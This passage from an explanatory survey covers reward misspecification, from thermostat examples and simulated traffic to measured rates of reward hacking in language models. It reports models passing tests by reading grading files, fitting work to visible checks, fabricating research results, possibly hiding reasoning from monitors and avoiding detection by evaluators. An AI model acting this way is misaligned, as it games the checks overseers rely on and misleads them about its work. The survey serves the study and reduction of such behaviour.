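| Kitchen always, attic 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy ranks the first policy above the second, but the true reward reverses that order. When policies can vary smoothly, a small loss on something the proxy includes can accompany a large gain on something it omits. Considering only policies that score near the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small adjustments of this kind.

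The result is more encouraging if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as all the policies that involve no chance. As long as at least two policies on the list lead to different behaviour, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function can be paired with an unhackable one that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. The proof gradually changes the true reward function until two policies that it ranked differently tie. The changed function is unhackable at that point because it has turned a preference into a tie without reversing any preference. But the theorem doesn't give the designer much freedom. In a small example with four policies, only one pair at a time could tie without making the whole reward function constant.

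The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of policies even if the learner would never come across one of them. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, although nobody need worry about such a policy. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies or by limiting how hard the system optimises. Experiments are needed to find out how often hacking occurs and how bad the results are.

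### More capable learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiment on faulty rewards. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated environments, trained systems on each proxy and scored the trained systems by the true reward. Some proxies gave the right aims the wrong weights. Others used a different measure of an aim, such as speed instead of journey time, or measured the aim in only part of the environment.

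| Environment | Proxies | Lowered the true reward | With a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Response to COVID-19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, a few self-driving cars share a road with many simulated human drivers, and cars on a ramp have to merge onto the highway. The true objective is mainly to keep the average journey short, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Systems with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while systems with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp.

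A made-up example shows why stopping increases the reward. Suppose ten cars are on a 3-kilometre stretch, one of them on the ramp. If that car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 150 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 120 seconds, but the tenth never arrives. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, so by the test above the reward is at fault.

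Pan and colleagues present most of their scores as graphs, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives figures for this task. A policy modelled on human driving had a true reward of about −2,280. Training on average speed lowered it to −57,380, roughly 25 times worse. The same learning method reached −930 when trained on the true reward, so it was able to learn the task.

Pan and colleagues also varied measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training on one proxy at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, but then raised the proxy reward while the true reward fell. Finer control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infections gave the COVID-19 system better information, but it also slightly lowered the true reward.

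In four of the nine cases, the true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size, because the larger network had found a different kind of policy. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning. The researchers tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted small network. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

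Not every proxy failed. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score. Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty, so the failure of five out of nine does not show how often ordinary reward functions fail.

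The insulin result also depends on which objective counts as the true one. The proxy measured medical risk, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues take the true objective to be the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator, but their true objective is the patient's health and their proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. By their objective, the treatment that Pan and colleagues count as a failure might well be a success.

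### Why a proxy that tracks the objective can stop doing so

Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic when people drive normally, because higher speeds then go with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers generally choose proxies this way, by imagining ordinary behaviour and finding a number that correlates with what they want.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes reward functions that were unrelated to the objective from the start. It also excludes mediocre results that are still slightly better than the base policy.

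A reward that correlates perfectly with the true reward under the base policy can still produce poor behaviour. Suppose the base policy is the 70° rule and the true reward is drive reduction, which gives +1 for each step towards 70° and −1 for each step away. Under this rule, the room moves towards 70° whenever the heater is on and away from it whenever the heater is off, so the heater reward has a correlation of 1 with the true reward.

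| Ten steps from 65° | Heater reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 70° rule | 7 | 4 |
| Always on | 10 | 0 |

The 70° rule never heats a room that is already at 70°, so the correlation contains no information about what happens in that case. Leaving the heater on earns its extra proxy reward in exactly those states. Similarly, human drivers rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp, so normal traffic provides no evidence about whether average speed is a good measure when one does.

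Pan and colleagues had also found that most of their proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even in systems that were hacking them. The exception was average speed in the merging task, which correlated negatively. Laidlaw and colleagues measured a clear positive correlation for average speed under human-like driving. The two results are compatible because the correlations were measured under different policies.

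The remedy is to let the system improve on the proxy but charge it for moving away from ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a new policy never does anything that the base policy never does, then:

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Each G is the new policy's gain over the base policy in average reward per step, using either the true reward or the proxy, and is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved, even though nobody has measured it.

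The χ² term grows quickly when a policy often does something that used to be rare. Suppose there are two kinds of behaviour. Moving from an even split to 60% and 40% gives a χ² of 0.04, while moving from 99% and 1% to an even split gives about 24. With a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the true reward, the first change is guaranteed to improve the true reward if it raises the proxy by more than 0.12 standard deviations. The second change has to raise the proxy by about 3 standard deviations for the same guarantee.

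Designers who train language models from human feedback already use a similar penalty. The usual version compares how likely the new and base policies are to choose each action in a given state. This comparison can miss changes that build up over time. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step differs little from the base policy in any single action, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the states that the policies reach as well as the actions they take.

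The next table gives the true reward (higher is better) in each of their five environments. "With penalty" means their χ² penalty on states and actions.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | With penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
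| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the COVID-19 task it achieved only 11%, presumably because the much better policies are very different from the base policy. On the grid, the system trained on the true reward scored slightly lower on that reward than the system trained with the penalty, so its lower score reflects a failure to learn.

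These figures use the penalty strength that worked best. A designer without the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. In the language model test, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers did not train on it because they found that a system could hack it too.

### Rates of reward hacking in language models

Developers now train many language models with automatic tests and graders. For example, a model writes a program and receives a reward if the program passes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that passing tests is a proxy for working code. A model can sometimes pass by finding the expected answers, fitting its work to the visible checks or interfering with the grader. If this works during training, the reward strengthens the habit, which may also affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

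Researchers usually measure reward hacking after training, on tasks the model has not seen. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reports how often OpenAI's o3 did it on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models data and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in the data for machine learning tasks that raises the score on a public test but not on hidden data.

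Laboratories publish some rates themselves in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes results on coding problems that have no honest solution. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most recent figures, which come from the safety company Gray Swan's tests of models in 25 scenarios.

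| Test | Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST | o3 | 0.7% |
| METR, RE-Bench | o3 | More than 43 times as common |
| Thaman | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Thaman | o3 | 11.8% |
| Thaman | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% |
| Prasad and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% |
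| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Hacking rates from different tests are not comparable, as the results for o3 show. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder and the set-up was different. Tests also differ in what they count as hacking. In their basic condition, Prasad and colleagues asked models only to raise the public score, which the shortcut does. The researchers actually wanted a solution that works on new data, but they said so only in a second condition.

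A low rate may also mean that a model did very little. Kimi K2.5 recorded no experiments in 99 of the 178 runs that Prasad and colleagues judged. In the runs where it recorded some, its rate was 46.8%.

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with that set-up. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. In its system card, which R&D World quotes, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

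### What reduces it

Repairing the test works best so far. Thaman's original set-up followed common practice and left grading files where the model could read them. A hardened version protected those files, checked each step and applied stricter rules to the output. These changes cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The hardened version puts into practice Skalse and colleagues' advice to restrict the available policies. Thaman expects it to become less effective as models find subtler shortcuts.

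Asking models not to cheat has given mixed results. In one set of METR's 2025 tests, which Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat". It rose to 95% when METR asked for methods the task's designer probably intended, and fell to 70% with two other wordings. Prasad and colleagues found that a rule against shortcuts lowered the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Asking models to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no real difference.

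Instructions against hacking may work better on some newer models. On the impossible coding problems, such an instruction lowered the hacking rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model, from 37.5% to 20.0% and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible computer-use tasks, it lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Reading a model's written reasoning catches many exploits. In Thaman's tests, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed the other 28%. Rogero warns against using such a monitor as part of the reward, because models can then learn to hide their reasoning while still hacking.

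### Whether more capable models hack more

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable language models do more reward hacking. Among the studies Rogero compares, one by the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The same was true on a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, of long programming tasks, more capable models hacked less.

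Thaman's results suggest that training affects how often a model hacks at least as much as capability does. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed nearly the same share of tasks correctly (88.5% and 87.9%), but Opus hacked 0% of the time and o3 hacked 11.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from examples and hacked 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement and hacked 13.9% of the time. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

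The difficulty of solving a task honestly also matters. When Thaman made the tasks harder without adding any shortcuts, all 13 models took shortcuts more often. The rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, although the smallest increases could be due to chance. If models take a shortcut when it is easier than the honest solution, greater capability could make shortcuts more or less common, because it makes both shortcuts and honest solutions easier to find.

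The pattern is less clear in the language model tests than in Pan and colleagues' experiments, possibly because an honest solution can earn full marks in many of those tests, and a model that can find one gains nothing by cheating. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, by contrast, stopping on the ramp scored higher than any ordinary driving, so a better learner was more likely to find it.

Some of the newest models have much lower rates. The seven with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for the next best model.

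But in one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, telling it in one sentence that the test measured agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1. These results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice describes them as very tentative. METR had already warned in June that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ruling this out would require deep access to a laboratory's internal systems, which outside evaluators do not normally get before a model's release.

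## Whether a reward written for one environment works in another

A learner that always finds the best policy for its reward can still behave badly when its designer moves it to a new environment. Suppose that in winter a heat pump warms a room by 1°F per step when it is on, and the room cools by 1°F per step when the pump is off. In summer the pump runs in reverse, so turning it on cools the room by 1°F per step, and when it is off the heat outside warms the room by 1°F per step.

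Two designers wrote rewards for this thermostat in winter. One rewarded following the sensible rule, giving +1 for every step in which the heat pump was on while the room was below 70°, or off otherwise. The other used Lambert's temperature reward, which gives +1 for every step in which the room is within 2° of 70°. The thermostat learns from scratch each season, in runs of ten steps, and always finds the best policy for its reward.

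| Reward | Winter, from 65° | Summer, from 75° |
|---|---|---|
| For following the rule | Heats to 70° and stays near it: 8 comfortable steps | Stays off while the room warms to 85°: none |
| For the temperature | Heats to 70° and stays near it: 8 comfortable steps | Cools to 70° and stays near it: 8 comfortable steps |

In summer, the rule reward gives the thermostat the full reward of 10 for letting a hot room get hotter. The temperature reward does not depend on whether the heat pump heats or cools, so the thermostat only has to learn what turning the pump on does in summer.

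### Shaping with winter built into it

Few designers would reward the rule so directly, but shaping can have the same effect. With a potential equal to minus the distance from 70° and no discounting, shaping gives +1 for each step towards 70° and −1 for each step away. A designer might write these bonuses as a table of temperatures and actions. Below 70°, "on" earns +1 and "off" earns −1. Above 70°, these are reversed, and at exactly 70° either action earns −1. The table gives the same bonuses as the potential all winter, but in summer it rewards the wrong action.

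| Summer plan, from 75° | Temperature reward | Bonuses from the winter table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool to 70° and stay near it | 8 | −10 | −2 |
| Off throughout | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general problem. If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s, the shaped reward for that state and action is:

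$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

The T in this formula is the training environment's transition function. In an environment where actions have different effects, taking action a in state s no longer leads to T(s, a), so the potentials don't cancel and the theorem that shaping preserves the best policy no longer applies.

A designer who writes shaping by hand can avoid this problem by measuring the temperature the room actually reaches. The problem is harder to avoid in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The expert's behaviour in one environment fits the plain reward and all its shaped versions equally well, so the learning method may return any of them.

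### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues therefore make the learned reward depend only on the state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour in training, then the two rewards differ only by a constant, so they have the same best policies whatever effects actions have. The proof assumes a form of reinforcement learning that gives a bonus for randomness, so the expert's choice probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

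The states of the training environment must also all be linked, directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if the system can reach both in one step from the same state. The ten-step room fails this condition because its temperature changes by 1° at every step, so it alternates between odd and even numbers whatever the thermostat does. An extra reward of 10 for every odd temperature would add the same amount to every plan, so no one could detect it from demonstrations. But if the owner installs a heater that can also hold the temperature steady, the best plan under that reward is to stay at 65° for all ten steps. If the training room sometimes stayed at the same temperature, all its states would be linked and this problem would not arise.

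Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. As worded, this is too strong, because shaping based on the state the system actually reaches also works under all dynamics.

Their method, AIRL, trains a network to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, while the learner trains to look more like the expert. The network's score for a step has two parts:

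$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The function g is used as the reward, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. This separates reward from value, which Marklund and colleagues found people's choices can mix together.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a maze after the researchers moved a wall. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. The other methods favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. In a harder test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs.

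| What the disabled ant used | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| The true reward, with new training | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward, with new training | 130.3 |
| An earlier method's state-only reward, with new training | −43.4 |
| A policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, while the ants in the last two rows did not move forwards at all. But the ant with AIRL's reward scored only about 41% as much as one trained on the true reward, so the learned reward only partly worked in the new environment.

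Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without the restriction. A state-only reward also cannot penalize energy use, which depends on the action, so it would not reward a thermostat for saving energy.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Another solution is to watch the expert in more than one environment. Winter demonstrations fit both the rule reward and the temperature reward. In summer the expert turns the heat pump on above 70°, so only the temperature reward fits both seasons.

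Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn a reward that works approximately under any dynamics. With demonstrations from only one environment, the reward is guaranteed to transfer only to small changes in the dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, optimizing a reward learned under one set of dynamics may produce the wrong policy under another.

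How much the environments differ affects whether a learned reward works in a new one. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, two environments differ just enough to pass an earlier mathematical test. The reward learned from an expert in each explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly, but it is the exact negative of the true reward and does badly in a third environment.

Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which it watches the expert next. It picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. With 100 small mazes to choose from, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as from 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked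 every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good.

These tests used at most 49 states, and the simulated experts were optimal in the sense the method assumes. Villin and colleagues also prove that if part of the reward makes no difference in any available environment, more demonstrations there will not reveal it. For example, we could learn what the thermostat should do in a hot room from a summer expert, but not from any number of winter experts.

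### When the target is wrong as well

All these results assume that people want the same thing in both environments. Suppose the occupants wear lighter clothes in summer and like the room between 74° and 78°. From 75°, the temperature reward leads the thermostat to cool the room to 70°, and they are comfortable for one step. The faulty rule reward leaves the heat pump off, and by luck they are comfortable for three steps, as the room passes through 76°, 77° and 78°. So even a reward that doesn't depend on how the machine works can depend on who is in the room and what they are wearing.

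### A task that no single penalty describes

The same objective may need different reward values in different environments. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu et al., 2017) gives an example in which an agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. One action takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The other usually takes it safely to the goal, but with probability p the agent enters a different bad state and stays there forever. The second action is always the right one, because it succeeds with probability 1 − p and the first never does.

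The designer gives +1 for the goal and −r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. A penalty of r at every step forever then adds up to r/(1 − 0.8), or 5r. Leaving out a discount that both actions share, the first action earns 0.8 − r and the second earns 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The right action therefore earns more only if:

$$r\,(1-5p) > 0.8\,p$$

| Chance of slipping | Penalty that produces the right action |
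|---|---|
| 0.10 | Above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | Above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | Above 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | None |

When the chance of slipping, p, is 0.3, the designer could get the right action only by rewarding bad states with more than 0.48 per step, which would encourage the agent to bump into things elsewhere. A discount factor nearer 1 makes it harder for a penalty to work, because p must be below 1 − γ, which is 1% when γ = 0.99. A reward that works now may therefore fail if the floor becomes more slippery. Similarly, some of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study worked only when food and water were close together.

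The example relies on all bad states having the same penalty. A designer who knew the layout could set a penalty of 0.8 for the state on the first route and none for the trap, which would work at any p below 1. But this reward would fail as soon as someone rearranged the room.

Littman and colleagues propose specifying the task in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In this example, the formula means "no bad state until the goal", and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. The right action is then best whatever the chance of slipping.

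A task written in ordinary temporal logic can be impossible to learn from experience. Suppose the agent must remain in a good state forever and has two actions, one that never fails and one that fails once in a million steps. The first satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, but a learner can't be sure of telling them apart in any fixed number of trials. Littman and colleagues therefore give each requirement a small chance of expiring at every step. If that chance is 10%, an action that fails once in a thousand steps satisfies the requirement about 99% of the time, so a small error in estimating the risk does little harm.

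The agent still learns from a reward, +1 for satisfying the formula, but its state now also records its progress on the task. This is the same remedy as recording whether a boiler has already run that day, and it also increases the number of states. In one example, a grid of 25 states grew to 98. Success is also all or nothing, so once the agent has bumped into one table, it has failed the task and has no reason to avoid the next table. A formula that keeps the room between 68° and 72° is no better than the temperature reward for people who want 76°.

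### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that designers choose a reward with particular environments in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments, but may be little evidence of what they want elsewhere.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on terrain with only dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward does not penalise because she never thought of it. If the robot maximises the reward as written, it drives straight through the lava.

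Their method describes a route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and a route earns the weighted sum. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy reward $\tilde{w}$ if it leads to good behaviour, by her true weights $w^*$, in the training environment $\tilde{M}$:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)$$

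Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average list of features the robot would collect in training if it followed the proxy, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the proxy. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written, so a proxy counts as evidence for w only if it scores higher under w than the alternatives would have.

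There was no lava in training, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde{Z}(w)$. The robot therefore learns a lot about dirt and grass from Alice's reward, but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose each dirt square has a reward weight of −1, and the weight for lava is equally likely to be −10, −1 or 10. A short route crosses four dirt squares and one of lava, and a long route crosses seven dirt squares.

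| Lava weight | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −7 |
| −1 | −5 | −7 |
| 10 | 6 | −7 |
| Average | −4.3 | −7 |
| Worst case | −14 | −7 |

Maximising the average reward doesn't help, because this is the same as treating the average weight as certain, and the robot takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the long one.

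A drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as "a giant pot of gold". If the new terrain is worth 10, the long route earns 13 fewer points. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route has the best worst case. The reference point that worked best in the paper's tests was the robot's average experience in training, which makes the robot prefer routes that resemble what it did in training.

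In simulated worlds where the robot could recognise each terrain, this method reliably kept it out of lava. The method also handled a version of the bad sensor, in which two sensors agreed throughout training and then one mistook lava for the target. The robot went to the target both sensors agreed on. When the robot had only raw readings and no category for lava, it still mostly avoided lava. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. It was then harder to find weights on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's categories, and the method still had to estimate the uncertainty in those weights.

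The method depends on Alice's reward working where she tested it. That is reasonable to assume, but some of the experts' rewards in Hungry Thirsty failed even in the easiest layout. β allows for random mistakes, but many of those experts made the same kind of mistake. The method also works only if the rewards it considers include one close to the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that better behaviour would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a similar method. A person compares how a system trained on the proxy behaves with how a trusted reference policy behaves, and the method corrects the proxy only where its reward was wrongly high. Alice might need to make only one comparison, between a robot in the lava and a robot on the path.

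*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is also cautious, but it counts as possible every reward that correlates well enough with the proxy. It trains the system against the worst of these, so the designer has to decide how much correlation is enough.

*GIFT* (2026) keeps the learned reward fixed and changes how new objects are interpreted. It uses a language model to infer what a person intended during training, then matches each new object to one from training that plays the same role, or treats it as a distraction. This could keep a robot from avoiding every new object, but a wrong match would make the robot overconfident.

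### Environments that change because of the system

The lava was there before the robot arrived, but some changes to an environment happen because people start using the system. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback and illustrate each with a thermostat.

| Kind of feedback | What changes | Thermostat example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The action, as the state changes | The furnace comes on when the room is cold |
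| Behavioural | The policy, as rewards come in | The thermostat learns how quickly to turn on the furnace to keep the room steady |
| Exogenous | The world around the system, as people use it | Finer control changes what a comfortable home is, or how much electricity a region uses |

A good reward can become wrong when the agent's actions change the people or markets around it, which is called exogenous feedback. A family that was happy in jumpers at 66° may find 66° cold after a winter at a steady 70°. Similarly, if a million thermostats with 3-kilowatt heaters all learn to heat during the same cheap hour, they could add up to 3 gigawatts to electricity demand, which may raise the price for that hour.

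In principle, the designer could bring these effects into the reward by training over a longer period. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that this is possible in practice, because the system would need to observe a great deal and plan very far ahead. It could also backfire. Gilbert warns in an earlier white paper that a video recommender that plans further ahead might learn to change its users' habits, making it harder to tell videos they value from videos that keep them hooked. A thermostat rewarded for going years without complaints might similarly earn more reward by getting people used to whatever temperature is cheapest.

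The white paper also argues that methods such as inverse reward design address only part of the problem. They try to recover what the designer wants, but people in a city or neighbourhood have competing interests, and a better estimate of one person's wishes cannot reconcile them. For example, a landlord and a tenant would still disagree about the cost of heating.

The proposed Reward Report is a document that designers keep revising after release. Its six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the reward, the people and institutions it affects, how the system works, how designers tested it, and how they will maintain it. The maintenance section sets a date for the next review and lists events that should trigger an earlier one, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a request from a group with the right to demand an audit. A changelog records each revision and the reason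 for it.

For a thermostat, the report might explain the choice of 70° and the default energy charge, and list empty houses and badly placed sensors as known problems. It could also track something outside the reward, such as how often people override the thermostat. A rise in overrides might mean that people's idea of comfort has changed, and would be a good reason to review the target.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues wrote example reports for four systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, which was designed to improve with feedback from its users. Their questions for Meta included how often the company would retrain the chatbot, which outputs would lead the company to take it offline, and who could veto its public use. The paper does not test whether writing such a report leads designers to correct a reward sooner. That probably depends on whether anyone has to act when a condition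 set out in the report is met.

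## Whether behaviour rewarded in one context carries over to others

The thermostat that moved from winter to summer learned from scratch each season, so only its reward had to carry over. Many systems instead stop learning when training ends, then apply what they learned to new situations. Such a system can learn behaviour that works only in training, even if the reward is also correct for the new situation.

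The argument for judging a reward by the habits it strengthens has four steps:

1. The behaviour was good in context A.
2. Rewarding it strengthened some tendency that produced it.
3. That tendency also acts in context B.
4. So the reward was good in general only if what the tendency does in B is good too.

Suppose a thermostat receives a reward for turning on the heater when the room is cold and somebody is home. At least three tendencies could have produced that action.

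| Tendency | Cold room, somebody home | Hot room | Cold room, nobody home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the heater on | Heats | Heats | Heats |
| Heat any room below 70° | Heats | Off | Heats |
| Heat when somebody is cold | Heats | Off | Off |

The reward is correct in all three cases, and nobody watching the thermostat in that room could tell which tendency was at work.

Behaviour that was rewarded in one context may not have been good even there. An automatic test may reward a program that only copied the expected answer. The return, which is the total reward for a run, also credits every action in that run, including mistakes. If the thermostat switches its heater off for a moment at 67° and reaches 70° anyway, the pause gets some of the credit. Over many runs this error mostly averages out, because runs without the pause get slightly higher returns.

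### How a reward in a cold room changes behaviour in a hot one

The other steps depend on how the learner works. Many methods adjust the policy directly. Suppose the thermostat's chance of turning its heater on in state s is:

$$\pi(\text{on} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot f(s)}}$$

Here f(s) is a list of features of the state and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. When the thermostat turns the heater on and receives a reward r, a simple learning rule changes the weights by:

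$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\,\bigl(1 - \pi(\text{on} \mid s)\bigr)\, f(s)$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the change. If all the weights start at 0, the thermostat heats half the time in every room. The table shows what happens after a single reward of 1 for heating a cold room, with α = 1.

| Features the policy uses | Chance of heating a cold room | Chance of heating a hot room |
|---|---|---|
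| A separate feature for each room | 62% | 50% |
| One feature, equal to 1 in both rooms | 62% | 62% |
| One equal to 1 in both rooms, and one equal to 1 only in the cold room | 73% | 62% |
| One feature, equal to 1 in the cold room and −1 in the hot room | 62% | 38% |

The same correct reward can improve the thermostat's behaviour in hot rooms, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Large neural networks use many of the same weights in different situations, and nobody chooses their features by hand, so the effect is hard to predict.

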